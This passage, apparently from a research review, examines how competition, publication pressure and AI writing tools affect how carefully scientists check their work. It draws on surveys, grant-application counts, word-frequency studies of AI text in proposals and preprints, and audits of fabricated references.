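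Scientists who expected a rival said they would take 11 months, and the others said 17. The difference in checking was much smaller. Those who expected a rival scored 3.4% lower overall on the six tasks, and between 5% and 10% lower on repeating key experiments and running additional ones. Some of the six months saved might come from working longer hours or doing less ambitious work. People may also be reluctant to admit, even in an anonymous survey, that they would skip a check, or may tick "thorough review" and then do a quicker one.

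Hill and Stein repeated the experiment in other fields, from ecology to social psychology. They contacted nearly 100,000 researchers and received 8,237 complete answers. Expecting a rival shortened the planned time in every field. It also lowered the checking score in ten of the eleven groups, and the fall was statistically significant in nine. A project's importance affected whether researchers expected a rival much more in protein research than in the other fields. Racing probably does more harm in a field like protein research, where everyone can see which problems are unsolved and agrees on which ones matter.

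### Repair by later teams, and a custom that disappeared

Competition can also lead to more checking. *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) reports interviews in which astronomers described "healthy" competition, where several groups have an interest in cross-checking one another's results, which makes the results more robust.

Similarly, Hill and Stein found that later deposits of the same proteins eventually closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality. But the first improvement took just over three years on average, and it usually required new crystals and new data, at roughly $120,000 a structure. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The top figure overstates the cost of racing because it includes every repeated structure, even those that were no better than the original. Repair is also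 easier here than in most fields, because anyone can look up a structure's scores and see that it needs redoing, whereas a hurried analysis in sociology or cell biology has no such scores.

Structural biologists once had a custom that reduced competitive pressure. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually didn't work on that protein, so the team could take its time over the model. As the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, the custom became too difficult to enforce, and scientists now keep quiet about what they are working on. The custom gave teams time to check their work, but it wasn't a verification norm because it didn't require anyone to check anything.

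Losing a race to publish hurts scientists, though less than people might suppose. Second-place projects are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and receive 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine from Hill's university. Structural biologists seem to hurry anyway, even though a scientist who takes an extra six months risks only about a fifth of the reward.

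### Productive places and positive results

The evidence about pressure to publish a lot is weaker than the evidence about pressure to publish first. *Do Pressures to Publish Increase Scientists' Bias?* (Fanelli, 2010) starts from the observation that journals prefer positive results, those that support the hypothesis being tested. If pressure to publish tempts researchers to drop or rework disappointing results, positive results should be more common where researchers publish more.

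Fanelli took a random sample of 1,316 papers from 2000 to 2007 that reported testing a hypothesis and whose corresponding authors worked in the United States. He recorded whether each paper supported its hypothesis, without looking at the author's address. He then compared these results with the number of papers that each state's academics produced per person with a doctorate.

Positive results were more common in the more productive states. For each additional paper per person, the odds of a positive result were about four times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from barely above 1 to 15. After Fanelli adjusted for research spending and the type of study, the odds ratio rose to 13, with an interval from 2 to 87, which leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. Productivity also varies only between states in this analysis, so the study has about 50 distinct values of it, however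 many papers it includes.

A larger problem is that productive states tend to have the best universities, whose researchers may be better at choosing hypotheses that turn out to be true. Fanelli accepts that he couldn't rule this out, but replies that better resources should then also be associated with more positive results, and higher research spending was associated with, if anything, fewer. He adds that in some states between 95% and 100% of papers were positive, including all or nearly all of the 54 from Michigan. No group of researchers is right that often, so some negative results must have been left out or changed before publication. This is a good argument that bias exists, but it doesn't show that productivity explains why some states have more of it.

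### Productive authors and retractions

Five years later, Fanelli reached a different conclusion with different data. In *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage*, Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015) collected 611 papers that journals retracted in 2010 and 2011 and 2,226 that they corrected. They compared each one with the papers printed just before and after it in the same journal, to control for differences between fields, journals and years. They examined one author per paper, choosing whoever had the most retractions or, failing that, the first or last author.

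One study tested whether pressure to publish causes misconduct by checking whether retractions were more common among highly productive authors and in countries that tie careers or university funding to publications. Productive authors with many citations were less likely to have a paper retracted and more likely to have one corrected. Retractions were no more common in countries where publications count towards individual careers, such as the United States and Germany, or towards universities' budgets, such as Britain and Australia. They were more common among early-career researchers and in countries without policies for handling misconduct.

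The study is much better designed than the 2010 one, and it is fair evidence against the idea that the most prolific scientists are the most dishonest. It is weaker evidence about whether pressure reduces care. Someone who publishes easily may feel little pressure, while a junior researcher with two papers and a contract about to end may feel a great deal. The finding about early careers would fit that, although Fanelli and colleagues found no sign that productivity mattered differently at different career stages. They also note that productive researchers may work at institutions that take integrity more seriously.

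Most retractions follow fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A researcher who doesn't rerun the code usually ends up with an error that nobody notices, or at worst with a correction. Fanelli and colleagues treat corrections as a sign of integrity, because authors mostly volunteer them and journals don't punish those who don't. But only papers with mistakes need correcting, so the higher rate of corrections among productive authors could mean that they are more honest about their errors, that they make more of them, or both.

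The introduction to *Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country?*, a later study of duplicated images in papers, describes the evidence linking misconduct to publication pressure as ambiguous, because surveys support the link but analyses of published papers have repeatedly failed to find it.

### Cash for papers

Fanelli and colleagues did find that one incentive, cash for publications, was associated with more retractions. Authors in China, South Korea and Turkey, which they classed as countries where researchers receive such payments, were more likely to have a paper retracted. The difference was statistically significant for last authors but not for first authors.

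With only three countries, nobody can separate the effect of the cash from the effects of everything else those countries share. Fanelli and colleagues also classed China and South Korea among the countries with hierarchical universities, where juniors rarely criticise seniors, which is another possible cause of misconduct. They accept that their data can't establish cause and effect.

A better test would compare departments within one country, before and after some of them introduced bonuses. Bonus schemes in China vary enough to make this comparison possible. In *China's science, technology, engineering, and mathematics (STEM) research environment*, 550 of 731 respondents said that their department or university rewarded papers in foreign English-language journals, usually with 500 to 5,000 yuan each. Schemes also differed within Beijing Normal University, where professors said that the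 geography department paid 5,000 yuan for any paper in a major index, while the environmental science department paid only for high-quality articles. The first scheme rewards volume and the second may not, so a study that grouped them together could miss opposite effects. The survey didn't test how the payments affect the quality of research.

### What researchers admit in surveys

Surveys can detect the ordinary lapses that retractions miss, but they rely on what people are willing to say. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity, which invited academics in every field and at every rank. The organisers sent 63,778 emails and received 6,813 complete responses. They could calculate a response rate only for the eight institutions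 that supported the survey, where it was 21.2%. If people who care about integrity were more likely to reply, the results understate the problem.

Respondents rated how often they had engaged in each of 11 questionable research practices in the past three years, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), and 51.3% gave at least one practice a score of 5 or more. Several of these practices involve poor checking, or poor records that make later checking harder: 17% often said too little about the flaws in their studies, 14.5% kept inadequate notes, and 14% cited selectively to support their own findings.

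The survey also measured several kinds of pressure. Each figure below is the odds ratio for frequently engaging in at least one questionable practice, per one-standard-deviation increase in one kind of pressure. All the figures come from one statistical model, which holds the other pressures constant.

| Pressure | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| To publish | 1.22 | 1.14 to 1.30 |
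| From workload | 1.04 | 0.98 to 1.11 |
| From competitiveness of the field | 1.04 | 0.98 to 1.12 |
| To win funding | 1.01 | 0.94 to 1.08 |

Only publication pressure has a clear link to frequent questionable practices, and its odds ratio of 1.22 is modest. For a typical respondent, it would raise the chance of frequently engaging in a questionable practice from about 51% to 56%. The survey took place at one point in time, so the link could also run the other way, because people who know they have cut corners may find it comforting to blame the pressure.

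The survey helps to explain why Fanelli's later study seemed to conflict with earlier surveys. It found no clear link between publication pressure and fabrication or falsification (odds ratio 1.09, interval 0.75 to 1.59). Pressure to publish may encourage small lapses without leading many people to commit fraud, and retraction counts mostly reflect fraud.

The survey also found that respondents agreed strongly with the norms of science, averaging 6.1 out of 7, but rated their colleagues only 4.2 for following them. People who held the norms more strongly, or who thought better of their colleagues' behaviour, reported fewer questionable practices, though these differences were somewhat smaller than the one for publication pressure. Respondents who expected reviewers to catch misconduct were less likely to admit to fabrication or falsification, but no less likely to admit to questionable practices.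 This may be because people know how little of their everyday work a reviewer can see.

Surveys elsewhere mostly point the same way but add little precision. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, a survey of 244 researchers in Ethiopia, found that the odds of misconduct were about three times as high among people under publication pressure, with an interval from 1.02 to 9.95. Economists who feel more pressure also admit to more unacceptable practices, according to work cited in *Questionable research practices among italian research psychologists*. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (Schneider, Allum and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in Britain, the United States, Croatia and Austria, and concluded that questionable practices are widespread but that researchers don't use them systematically. Many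 surveys miss this distinction because they count someone who has once left out an awkward result the same as someone who does it in every paper.

Surveys rarely follow the same population for long enough to show whether norms are weakening. *Research Integrity Attitudes and Behaviors are Difficult to alter* is an exception, reporting on PhD candidates in Norway between 2010 and 2020. Their attitudes to integrity changed little, and about 1% admitted to serious misconduct. So new researchers' sense of what was right did not generally weaken before AI tools arrived, at least in one wealthy country.

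### Pressure from grants

These studies measure competition for grants less well than they measure other pressures. In the Dutch survey, researchers felt it more strongly than pressure to publish, averaging 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.9, and postdocs and assistant professors felt it most. Yet it had almost no link with questionable practices once the other pressures were held constant.

Grants could reduce care in at least two ways. One is that writing proposals takes time away from research, a concern Hill and Stein mention in a policy brief. If lost time were the main problem, people with heavy workloads should admit to more lapses, but the Dutch survey found only a weak link between workload and admitted lapses.

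The other way is through publications. Applicants need papers to impress grant panels, so competition for money may make them feel pressure to publish more. The two pressures were correlated among the Dutch respondents. But holding publication pressure constant removes this effect, so the odds ratio of 1.01 doesn't show that grant competition is harmless. A researcher who rushed out three papers to strengthen an application would be counted in the results as under pressure to publish.

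## Growth in grant applications and papers since 2022

Competition for research money has increased sharply since those surveys, at least in Europe, and researchers are also posting far more papers. Both increases followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so AI is a plausible cause, but the number of applications also depends on budgets, eligibility rules and politics. The rising counts are fairly good evidence that research documents have become easier to produce, but much weaker evidence that authors check their work less.

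### Applications for grants

The broadest figures come from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies funding in partnership with funders. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports on hundreds of thousands of applications to 12 funders. Applications rose 17% between 2022 and 2024, then by about a third in 2025, which put them 57% above the 2022 level. Over the three years, growth ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie (MSCA) postdoctoral fellowships, which pay early-career researchers to work in another country.

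James Wilsdon, who runs RoRI, and Geraint Rees of University College London think AI has played a significant part, since the increase began soon after ChatGPT came out. They also accept that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" how far AI is responsible, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). The timing alone doesn't show how much AI contributed, because the largest rise came in 2025, when chatbots were much better but cuts to American science budgets also sent some researchers looking for money in Europe.

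The latest European calls show how much growth differs between schemes. The European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026) gives the fellowship figures, and MSCA-GLOPOL's *European Commission Announces Submission Figures for MSCA Doctoral Networks 2026 Call* (2026) gives those for Doctoral Networks, which pay groups of institutions to train PhD students. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) covers the European Research Council (ERC) grants for early-career researchers, and the ERC (2026) published the figures for its Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers. The success rates for the latest calls are projections because the panels have not yet finished.

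| Scheme | Previous call | Latest call | Growth | Success rate, previous | Success rate, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships | 17,066 | 21,627 | 27% | 9.6% | about 7% |
| MSCA Doctoral Networks | 1,616 | 1,939 | 20% | about 9% | about 8% |
| ERC Starting Grants | 4,807 | 7,710 | 60% | 8.8% | 4.8% |
| ERC Advanced Grants | about 3,330 | 3,458 | 4% | about 8% | about 8.5% |

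The MSCA fellowships now receive about three times as many applications as in 2022. In October 2026 the European Commission added more than €210 million for the two MSCA schemes (*Over €210 million boost for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions*, 2026). The extra money should raise their success rates somewhat.

### Causes other than AI

The ERC's 60% rise in Starting Grant applications is probably the worst evidence about AI, because the eligibility rules changed with the same call. Researchers could previously apply between two and seven years after their PhD. They can now apply at any point in the first ten years, which doubles the number of eligible years. If people in the newly eligible years had applied as often as everyone else, applications would have doubled even without AI. Growth under the old rule was slower, at 13% and then 22% in the two previous calls, according to The Brussels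 Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026).

The ERC also cut the budget for the latest call from €705 million to €594 million and the number of awards from 421 to 373, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). This had a smaller effect on the success rate, which would still have fallen to about 5.5% with 421 awards.

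Advanced Grants are a useful comparison because their applicants had the same AI tools. Applications grew by 31% in 2025 but only 4% in 2026, although the tools had improved a great deal in between. This suggests that better tools don't always bring large increases in applications. Growth may have slowed because senior researchers use AI differently, or because most of those with a plausible project had already applied.

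Migration from the United States is harder to assess. *Is academic research becoming too competitive?* (Naddaf, 2025), a *Nature* news article, reports that 1,238 of some 17,000 MSCA fellowship applications in 2025 came from countries outside the EU and its associated partners, and that researchers in the United States submitted nearly half of those. That is about 600 applications, while the total rose by nearly 7,000 from 2024. But in the 2026 figures, the Commission sorts proposals by the country of the organisation that coordinates them. If it did so in 2025 too, an application from a researcher in Boston with a Spanish university would be counted under Spain, and the number of applicants trying to leave the United States could be much larger.

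Growth also varies among national funders. Naddaf reports that early-career applications to the German research foundation rose by 20% in the first eight months of 2025, and that applications to the Swedish Research Council rose significantly over three years. Applications to the Research Council of Norway haven't changed much, though Norwegian researchers can use the same chatbots as Swedish ones. At UKRI, applications almost doubled between 2017–18 and 2024–25, while the success rate fell from 36% to 19%. Most of that period was before ChatGPT, so the total doesn't show how much of the growth AI could have caused.

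Applications to other funders were growing long before then. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of science outside medicine, received about 40% more proposals in the late 2000s than in 2001, and its success rate fell from 27% in 2002 to 20–22% in 2004–2008, according to *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding*.

Low success rates can lead to even lower ones, because people who fail tend to apply again. *The time has come for big changes to improve research funding* describes this loop and predicts that AI agents will make it worse. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 new people apply to a funder in each round, the funder makes 300 awards, and half of those who fail try again in the next round. Applications settle at 1,700 per round, with a success rate of about 18%. Now suppose AI makes it so easy to rework an old proposal that 70% of those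 who fail try again. Applications climb over several rounds to about 2,630, which is 55% more, and the success rate drops to 11%, even though the number of new applicants and new ideas hasn't changed.

RoRI's figures count applications, not applicants, so they can't separate growth in repeat applications from growth in the number of researchers seeking funding. The difference matters for verification because a researcher who submits a revised proposal for the third time has not necessarily rushed any research.

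### Traces of AI in proposals

Another way to look for AI's influence is to examine the text of proposals and grant abstracts, as *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does. Funders almost never release rejected proposals, but two large American universities gave the team every proposal, funded or rejected, that their researchers had submitted to NSF and NIH with start dates from 2021 to 2025. The team analysed these proposals, about 1,600 to NSF and 4,100 to NIH, along with the abstracts of about 131,000 grants that the two agencies had awarded.

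Their method doesn't try to decide whether a person or a machine wrote a given abstract. It compares word frequencies. Qian and colleagues took abstracts from 2021, before chatbots were common, and measured how often each word appeared. They then asked a 2023-era OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, to rewrite the same abstracts, and measured the frequencies again. If P is the first distribution and Q the second, a text with a share α of AI-modified sentences should have words distributed roughly as

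(1 − α)P + αQ.

The estimate of AI use, α, is the value that best fits the words in the text. It was flat until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023 in both submitted and funded proposals. Abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and another with an α of around 10% to 15%.

The team then asked whether proposals with more AI text did better. They used investigator fixed effects, which means they compared each researcher's proposals only with that researcher's other proposals. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because people who adopt new tools early may also be better connected or work in better-funded fields. The within-person comparison removes the influence of anything that stays constant about a researcher, such as talent or taste in topics, but it also leaves out anyone who submitted only one proposal.

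Among NIH applications from the same researcher, those with a high α (the 75th percentile) were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with a low α (the 25th percentile). This is a large difference given that NIH funded 13% of project grant applications in 2025, although the success rate at these two universities may be higher. The team found no significant relationship at NSF.

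Proposals with more AI text were also more similar to the work each agency had recently funded. Qian and colleagues measured this with a model that places scientific texts close together when their content is similar. They calculated each abstract's average distance from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year, then ranked the abstracts by that distance. Among funded grants, those with high AI use ranked about 5 places out of 100 lower than those with low AI use at NSF, and about 4 places lower at NIH.

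The similarity seems to lie in the projects themselves rather than in a uniform prose style produced by AI. As a test, a model rewrote the 2021 abstracts, changing the wording but keeping the science, and the average distance barely changed. Researchers who used AI also had not moved away from their own earlier topics.

Funded NIH grants with more AI text led to about 5% more papers, but not to significantly more papers among the most cited 5% in their field. The amount of AI text in NSF grants showed no relationship with output. These figures cover only the first year or two of each grant.

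Fixed effects can't control for factors that change from one proposal to the next. A researcher might write a daring proposal by hand and have AI draft a safe follow-up to a project that already works. Safe follow-ups may well suit NIH reviewers and quickly produce ordinary papers. AI use would then correlate with all of these outcomes without causing them. Qian and colleagues therefore call their results correlations. They suggest that NIH may reward incremental projects more than NSF does, but they did not test this.

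Naser (2026) used a simpler method on a larger set of 221,425 funded abstracts, from late 2017 to mid-2026. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* compares how often 68 words and phrases that language models overuse appeared in the abstracts before and after ChatGPT's release.

| Funder | Abstracts | Markers per 100,000 words, before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 96,020 | 275 | 417 | 52% |
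| NIH | 80,496 | 267 | 339 | 27% |
| UKRI | 44,909 | 224 | 344 | 54% |

Longer texts don't explain the rise, because abstracts and sentences stayed about the same length. At NSF and UKRI, the rise was largest in units close to technology and computing, and smallest in fields such as the geosciences and the humanities.

These averages don't show how many researchers use AI. To estimate that, Naser counted how many more abstracts than expected used marker words heavily enough to have ranked in the top 1% or 5% before ChatGPT. By this measure, researchers used AI substantially in at least one in 25 to one in 12 funded NSF abstracts, depending on the cut-off. The estimate assumes that people's own writing style has not changed.

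The marker words have recently fallen well below their 2024–2025 peaks in NSF and UKRI abstracts, but have kept rising in NIH abstracts. The declines may mean that researchers are using AI less, but newer models may also overuse different words, and people who know about the markers may delete them. Naser warns that the marker rate is therefore not a stable measure. Qian and colleagues' method depends less on one model, since they got broadly consistent results with three other model families, but it too can only recognise the kinds of text it has samples of. Because the AI tools were changing over the same period, the wording of abstracts is not enough to establish whether AI caused the jump in applications in 2025 and 2026.

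### Whether polish still signals quality

If AI helps weak proposals more than strong ones, panels should find it harder to tell them apart. Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026) reports that Rees calls this "quality compression", in which the worst proposals improve and the best stay where they were.

Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, found that about 5% of MSCA fellowship proposals in the latest evaluations scored below the 70% quality threshold, compared with about 20% in earlier years. They argue that AI has separated the form of a proposal from its scientific substance.

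Scores have also bunched near the top. *Hypercompetition, score compression and AI co-authorship* (Kamerlin, 2026) reports that most of the 16 panels had a cut-off between 96 and 97 out of 100. In 13 of them, at least a fifth of proposals scored 93 or more. Kamerlin is a chemist who wrote the column after her postdoc had just missed out with 96.4. Reviewers can't reliably tell a 96 from a 97, so outcomes near the cut-off are close to chance.

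Kamerlin also explored how little work a good score might take. Only half of the marks in this scheme are for excellence, and the rest depend on factors such as the host's plans and the expected impact. Even the excellence section covers training and the exchange of knowledge between the fellow and the host laboratory. Google's Gemini 3 wrote a detailed and plausible plan for such an exchange from a two-sentence prompt. The column doesn't include a test of whether reviewers would have scored the plan highly, but a panel learns very little about an applicant from a section like this if anyone can produce it in a minute.

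Still, AI isn't the only possible cause of high scores. Reviewers who know that only a 96 will win may give a 96 to any proposal they like. Applicants had also learned to write to the criteria long before chatbots. In interviews for an older study, *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria*, a panel member at a funder with a 6% success rate said it was "probably impossible to pick whose grant is better". Another thought that panels can no longer distinguish among the best proposals once the success rate falls below about 20%. By that standard, chance already played a part in the previous round of every scheme in the table of European calls.

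Munger explains in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* why this is worse for grants than for papers. A better-written paper may be more useful to its readers, even if it makes publication decisions more random. A grant application has hardly any readers besides the panel, and the money is fixed, so a more polished application mainly takes the grant from somebody else. If the 4-point advantage at NIH is real, every applicant has a reason to use AI, but none will be better off once they all do.

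The growth in applications also changes what panels base their decisions on. Rees and Wilsdon want funders to put less weight on the written proposal and more on the research team and its record. That makes sense if proposals no longer carry much information. But the change would strengthen the incentive to publish quickly unless panels consider the soundness of earlier work as well as its quantity.

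### Papers and preprints

The growth in papers is easiest to see on arXiv. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on arXiv's official blog, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. In September 2026, arXiv received 40,363. Monthly submissions therefore roughly doubled in eight years, growing about 10% a year, and roughly doubled again in the next two, growing about 40% a year. The artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's response.

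Some of this growth reflects the boom in AI as a subject. The sixfold rise in one category comes from more people working on AI as well as more people writing with it. Boboris reports that submissions per author have also risen sharply across open repositories, and attributes part of the increase to advanced AI tools.

On 1 October, arXiv began to cap how many papers each person can submit. That month it received 42,152, a record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This suggests that many researchers are each submitting a little more, since the cap should have reduced the total if a small group of extremely prolific people had produced most of the growth. However, one month is limited evidence, and co-authors can take turns as the submitter to get around the cap.

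Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues directly estimated how AI affects output in an analysis of more than two million preprints, published in *Science* in December 2025. The preprints came from arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (for social science), and dated from 2018 to mid-2024. Like Qian and colleagues, they detected AI use from the distribution of words in abstracts. They counted an author as an AI adopter from the first abstract their method flagged, and looked at how many papers the author posted afterwards. Adopters posted about a third more papers on arXiv and over 50% more on bioRxiv and SSRN. The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom write in English as a second language.

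These figures may be too high. Someone who posts ten papers gives the detector ten chances to flag one, so the apparent date of adoption will tend to fall in a busy period. The figures may also be too low for today, since the data end in mid-2024, before agents could run a whole analysis.

The gains are far bigger than the 5% that Qian and colleagues found for NIH grants. Qian and colleagues suggest this is because AI has so far sped up writing more than research. A biologist with a grant still has to grow the cells and run the experiments. People who already have results, or who need only a computer to get them, can turn them into papers much faster.

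This difference also affects the incentive to check. In the earlier example, a laboratory spends 200 hours producing a paper and 50 checking it, and it gains by skipping the check if the expected penalty is below 0.2 papers. If AI shortens production but not checking, and the laboratory finishes 5% more papers as a result, that threshold rises only to 0.21. It rises to 0.27 if the laboratory finishes a third more papers, and to 0.3 if it finishes 50% more. On these numbers, the incentive to skip checks has grown noticeably for researchers who mostly write and compute, but hardly at all for those who mostly do experiments.

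A laboratory with a stronger temptation to cut back on checking doesn't have to do so. If it cuts production time from 200 hours per paper to 138 and still spends 50 hours checking each one, it will post a third more papers in the same total time, each as well checked as before. More papers are therefore not evidence of less checking per paper. To show that checking had declined, someone would have to look in the papers for errors that a check would have caught.

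Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex prose is no longer a reliable sign of quality. More complex prose went with a higher chance of journal publication among preprints without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among those with such signs. Editors and grant panels that used to take sophisticated writing as a hint of careful work now have to look for something else.

### Reviewers and moderators

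The number of people who assess applications and papers has not doubled. arXiv's moderators are volunteers, and the September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. Overloaded moderators let through more nonsense, but even with more time they wouldn't catch a wrong number in a table, because they don't check results.

engrXiv, a smaller preprint server for engineering, had a similar experience, described in engrXiv's *wrap of 2025* (2025). Around the middle of that year, AI tools became able to write engineering papers coherent enough "to pass a casual glance", and many more of them arrived. The moderators responded by becoming stricter, and they declined roughly half of all submissions. They also planned to recruit more volunteers and build tools to help them. In this case a flood of papers led to more screening than before, though at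 the expense of the volunteers' time.

Journals had trouble finding reviewers even before the recent growth. The figures on review invitations that Achim cites end in 2024, just as arXiv's growth accelerated, so they don't show how reviewers have coped since.

The people who review papers also review grant applications. If three experts read each MSCA fellowship proposal, the 2026 call needs about 65,000 readings, compared with about 21,000 in 2022, and over nine in ten of the 2026 readings will be of proposals that fail. A specialist who spends a week on these has a week less for reviewing papers or checking their own. Competition for grants can therefore directly reduce checking even if no author becomes less careful, though nobody seems to have measured how much paper reviewing it displaces.

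### Formulaic papers from public health data

Public health data is one area in which researchers have examined the additional papers. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US government survey, combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. Anyone can download the data, which cover hundreds of variables in a form software can easily read. This makes it simple to pick one factor, such as a vitamin level, and one disease, test whether they are associated, and write up the result.

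Tulsi Suchak and colleagues searched for papers of this kind and reported in *PLOS Biology* in 2025 that they had found an average of 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Matt Spick, a member of the team, had been seeing a stream of strikingly similar manuscripts as an editor at *Scientific Reports*.

The growth was concentrated in China. Up to 2020, 2 of the 25 papers had a first author based there, compared with 292 of 316 from 2021. Chatbots became available almost everywhere at about the same time, so AI alone can't explain the concentration. Local incentives to publish, or paper mills, must account for much of it, with AI perhaps making the papers quicker to write. Suchak and colleagues did not establish how many of the papers AI had helped to write.

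If researchers test 100 factors that have nothing to do with a disease, about five will appear to be linked to it by chance. A false discovery correction accounts for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Suchak and colleagues applied this correction across 28 papers that each linked a single factor to depression, and only 13 of the associations remained statistically significant.

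The other 15 are not necessarily wrong, and the team had no similar set of older papers for comparison, so the result doesn't show that authors had become less careful. It does show a kind of error that checking one paper at a time can miss. An author could have rerun the code, confirmed every number and read every reference, and the paper would still have passed. The problem appears only when someone counts how many other people have tested the same data, which was not the job of each paper's authors or its two or three reviewers.

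## Fabricated references as a measure of unchecked work

Fabricated references, which are citations to works that don't exist, are the most useful errors to count among those a simple check would catch. Anyone can search for the title and learn in a minute or two whether the work is real. Most other errors take a specialist to find and are open to dispute, so nobody can count them across a million papers.

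### What a false reference can reveal

When a fabricated reference appears in print, nobody who handled the paper both looked for the cited work and acted on failing to find it. The author wasn't necessarily careless. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, told Lin (2026) in the Chinese interview *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked every reference, because he knew that chatbots invent them. A journal editor still queried one, a false reference that the chatbot had added and Topaz had missed.

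The number of fabricated references in print depends on more than checking. Let s be the share of references that authors take from an AI tool, h the share of those that the tool invents, and c the chance that somebody catches an invented one. The share of printed references that are fabricated is then roughly

r = s × h × (1 − c).

Suppose authors take 10% of their references from a tool that fabricates a fifth of the references it supplies, and somebody catches 90% of the fabrications. About 0.2% of printed references are then fabricated. If the authors take 20% from the tool and check just as carefully, the figure doubles to 0.4%. A rise in the share of printed references that are fabricated (r) therefore doesn't prove that the share of fabrications caught (c) has fallen.

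Counting fabricated references also misses many other errors, including wrong numbers, faulty code, and real papers cited for claims they don't make. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, believe this last error is more common than fabrication.

References to works that don't exist also predate chatbots. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes one that papers dated 2019 and 2021 had already cited. Google Scholar can create an entry for such a work because another paper cites it, so an author who looks it up may wrongly conclude that it exists. Xu and colleagues found 16 AI conference papers that cite a real work under the same wrong title, possibly because a conference website's "cite" button supplied that title.

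Detection software also makes mistakes. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) first estimated that 17% of references in surveys of language-model research were fabricated, but lowered the figure to about 0.14% after checking the source files of 50 surveys. The software had misread and misclassified genuine references. If a program wrongly flags one genuine reference in a thousand, an audit of 100 million references produces 100,000 false alarms. Auditors therefore have to check each flagged reference, or measure how often the program flags references in papers written before chatbots existed and subtract that rate.

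### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao and colleagues subtracted a baseline. They collected 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025. Most came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. The rest came from a random tenth of the recent papers in PubMed Central, an American archive of biomedical journal articles, which let them see whether peer-reviewed papers have the same problem. Their *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* sets out the procedure:

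1. They extracted the title of each reference, dropped the 18% that had none, and searched for the rest in two large open databases. A title counted as found if it differed from a real one by at most three characters, or met one of two looser rules. This step matched 95.1% of references.
2. A language model removed items that weren't meant to be academic works, such as news articles, and extracted again any titles that the software had garbled. After a second search, 1.54% remained unmatched.
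3. They looked for these on Google Scholar. A reference passed if Google Scholar had a record of the work itself or if at least three records cited or mentioned it. One mention wasn't enough, since it might come from the very paper under examination.

Some genuine works fail all three steps, for example because no database covers the journal. The share of unmatched references stayed roughly level from 2020 until late 2022, as one would expect of ordinary errors, and then rose. Zhao and colleagues estimated the rise with the regression

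U = α + εₜ + γᵥ + error,

where U is 1 for an unmatched reference and 0 for a matched one. The term εₜ is the change between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and month t. The term γᵥ absorbs lasting differences between the journals and other venues that authors cite, so a shift towards citing obscure journals doesn't look like fabrication. Multiplying εₜ by the number of references in a month gives the estimated number of fabricated ones.

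| Collection | References audited | Fabricated share, August 2025 | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million (sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 (scaled up) |

The data stop in August 2025, so Zhao and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the monthly numbers and extended it to December. This gave an estimate of 146,932 fabricated references for 2025 across the four collections. Because a third of the year is projected, the last few digits are not meaningful. Their lenient matching rules should make the estimate too low. It could be too high if genuine works became harder to match after 2022, for example because databases fell behind the growing literature.

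There is separate evidence that AI caused most of the rise. arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same is true of individual papers.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, although researchers were already using chatbots to write in early 2023. Topaz's team saw a similar delay in journals and attributed it to the 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. That can't explain the delay on arXiv, where preprints appear within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI tools only later became able to search the web and assemble reference lists. If so, the rise came at least partly from an increase in s, the share of references that authors take from AI.

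### Which papers and authors

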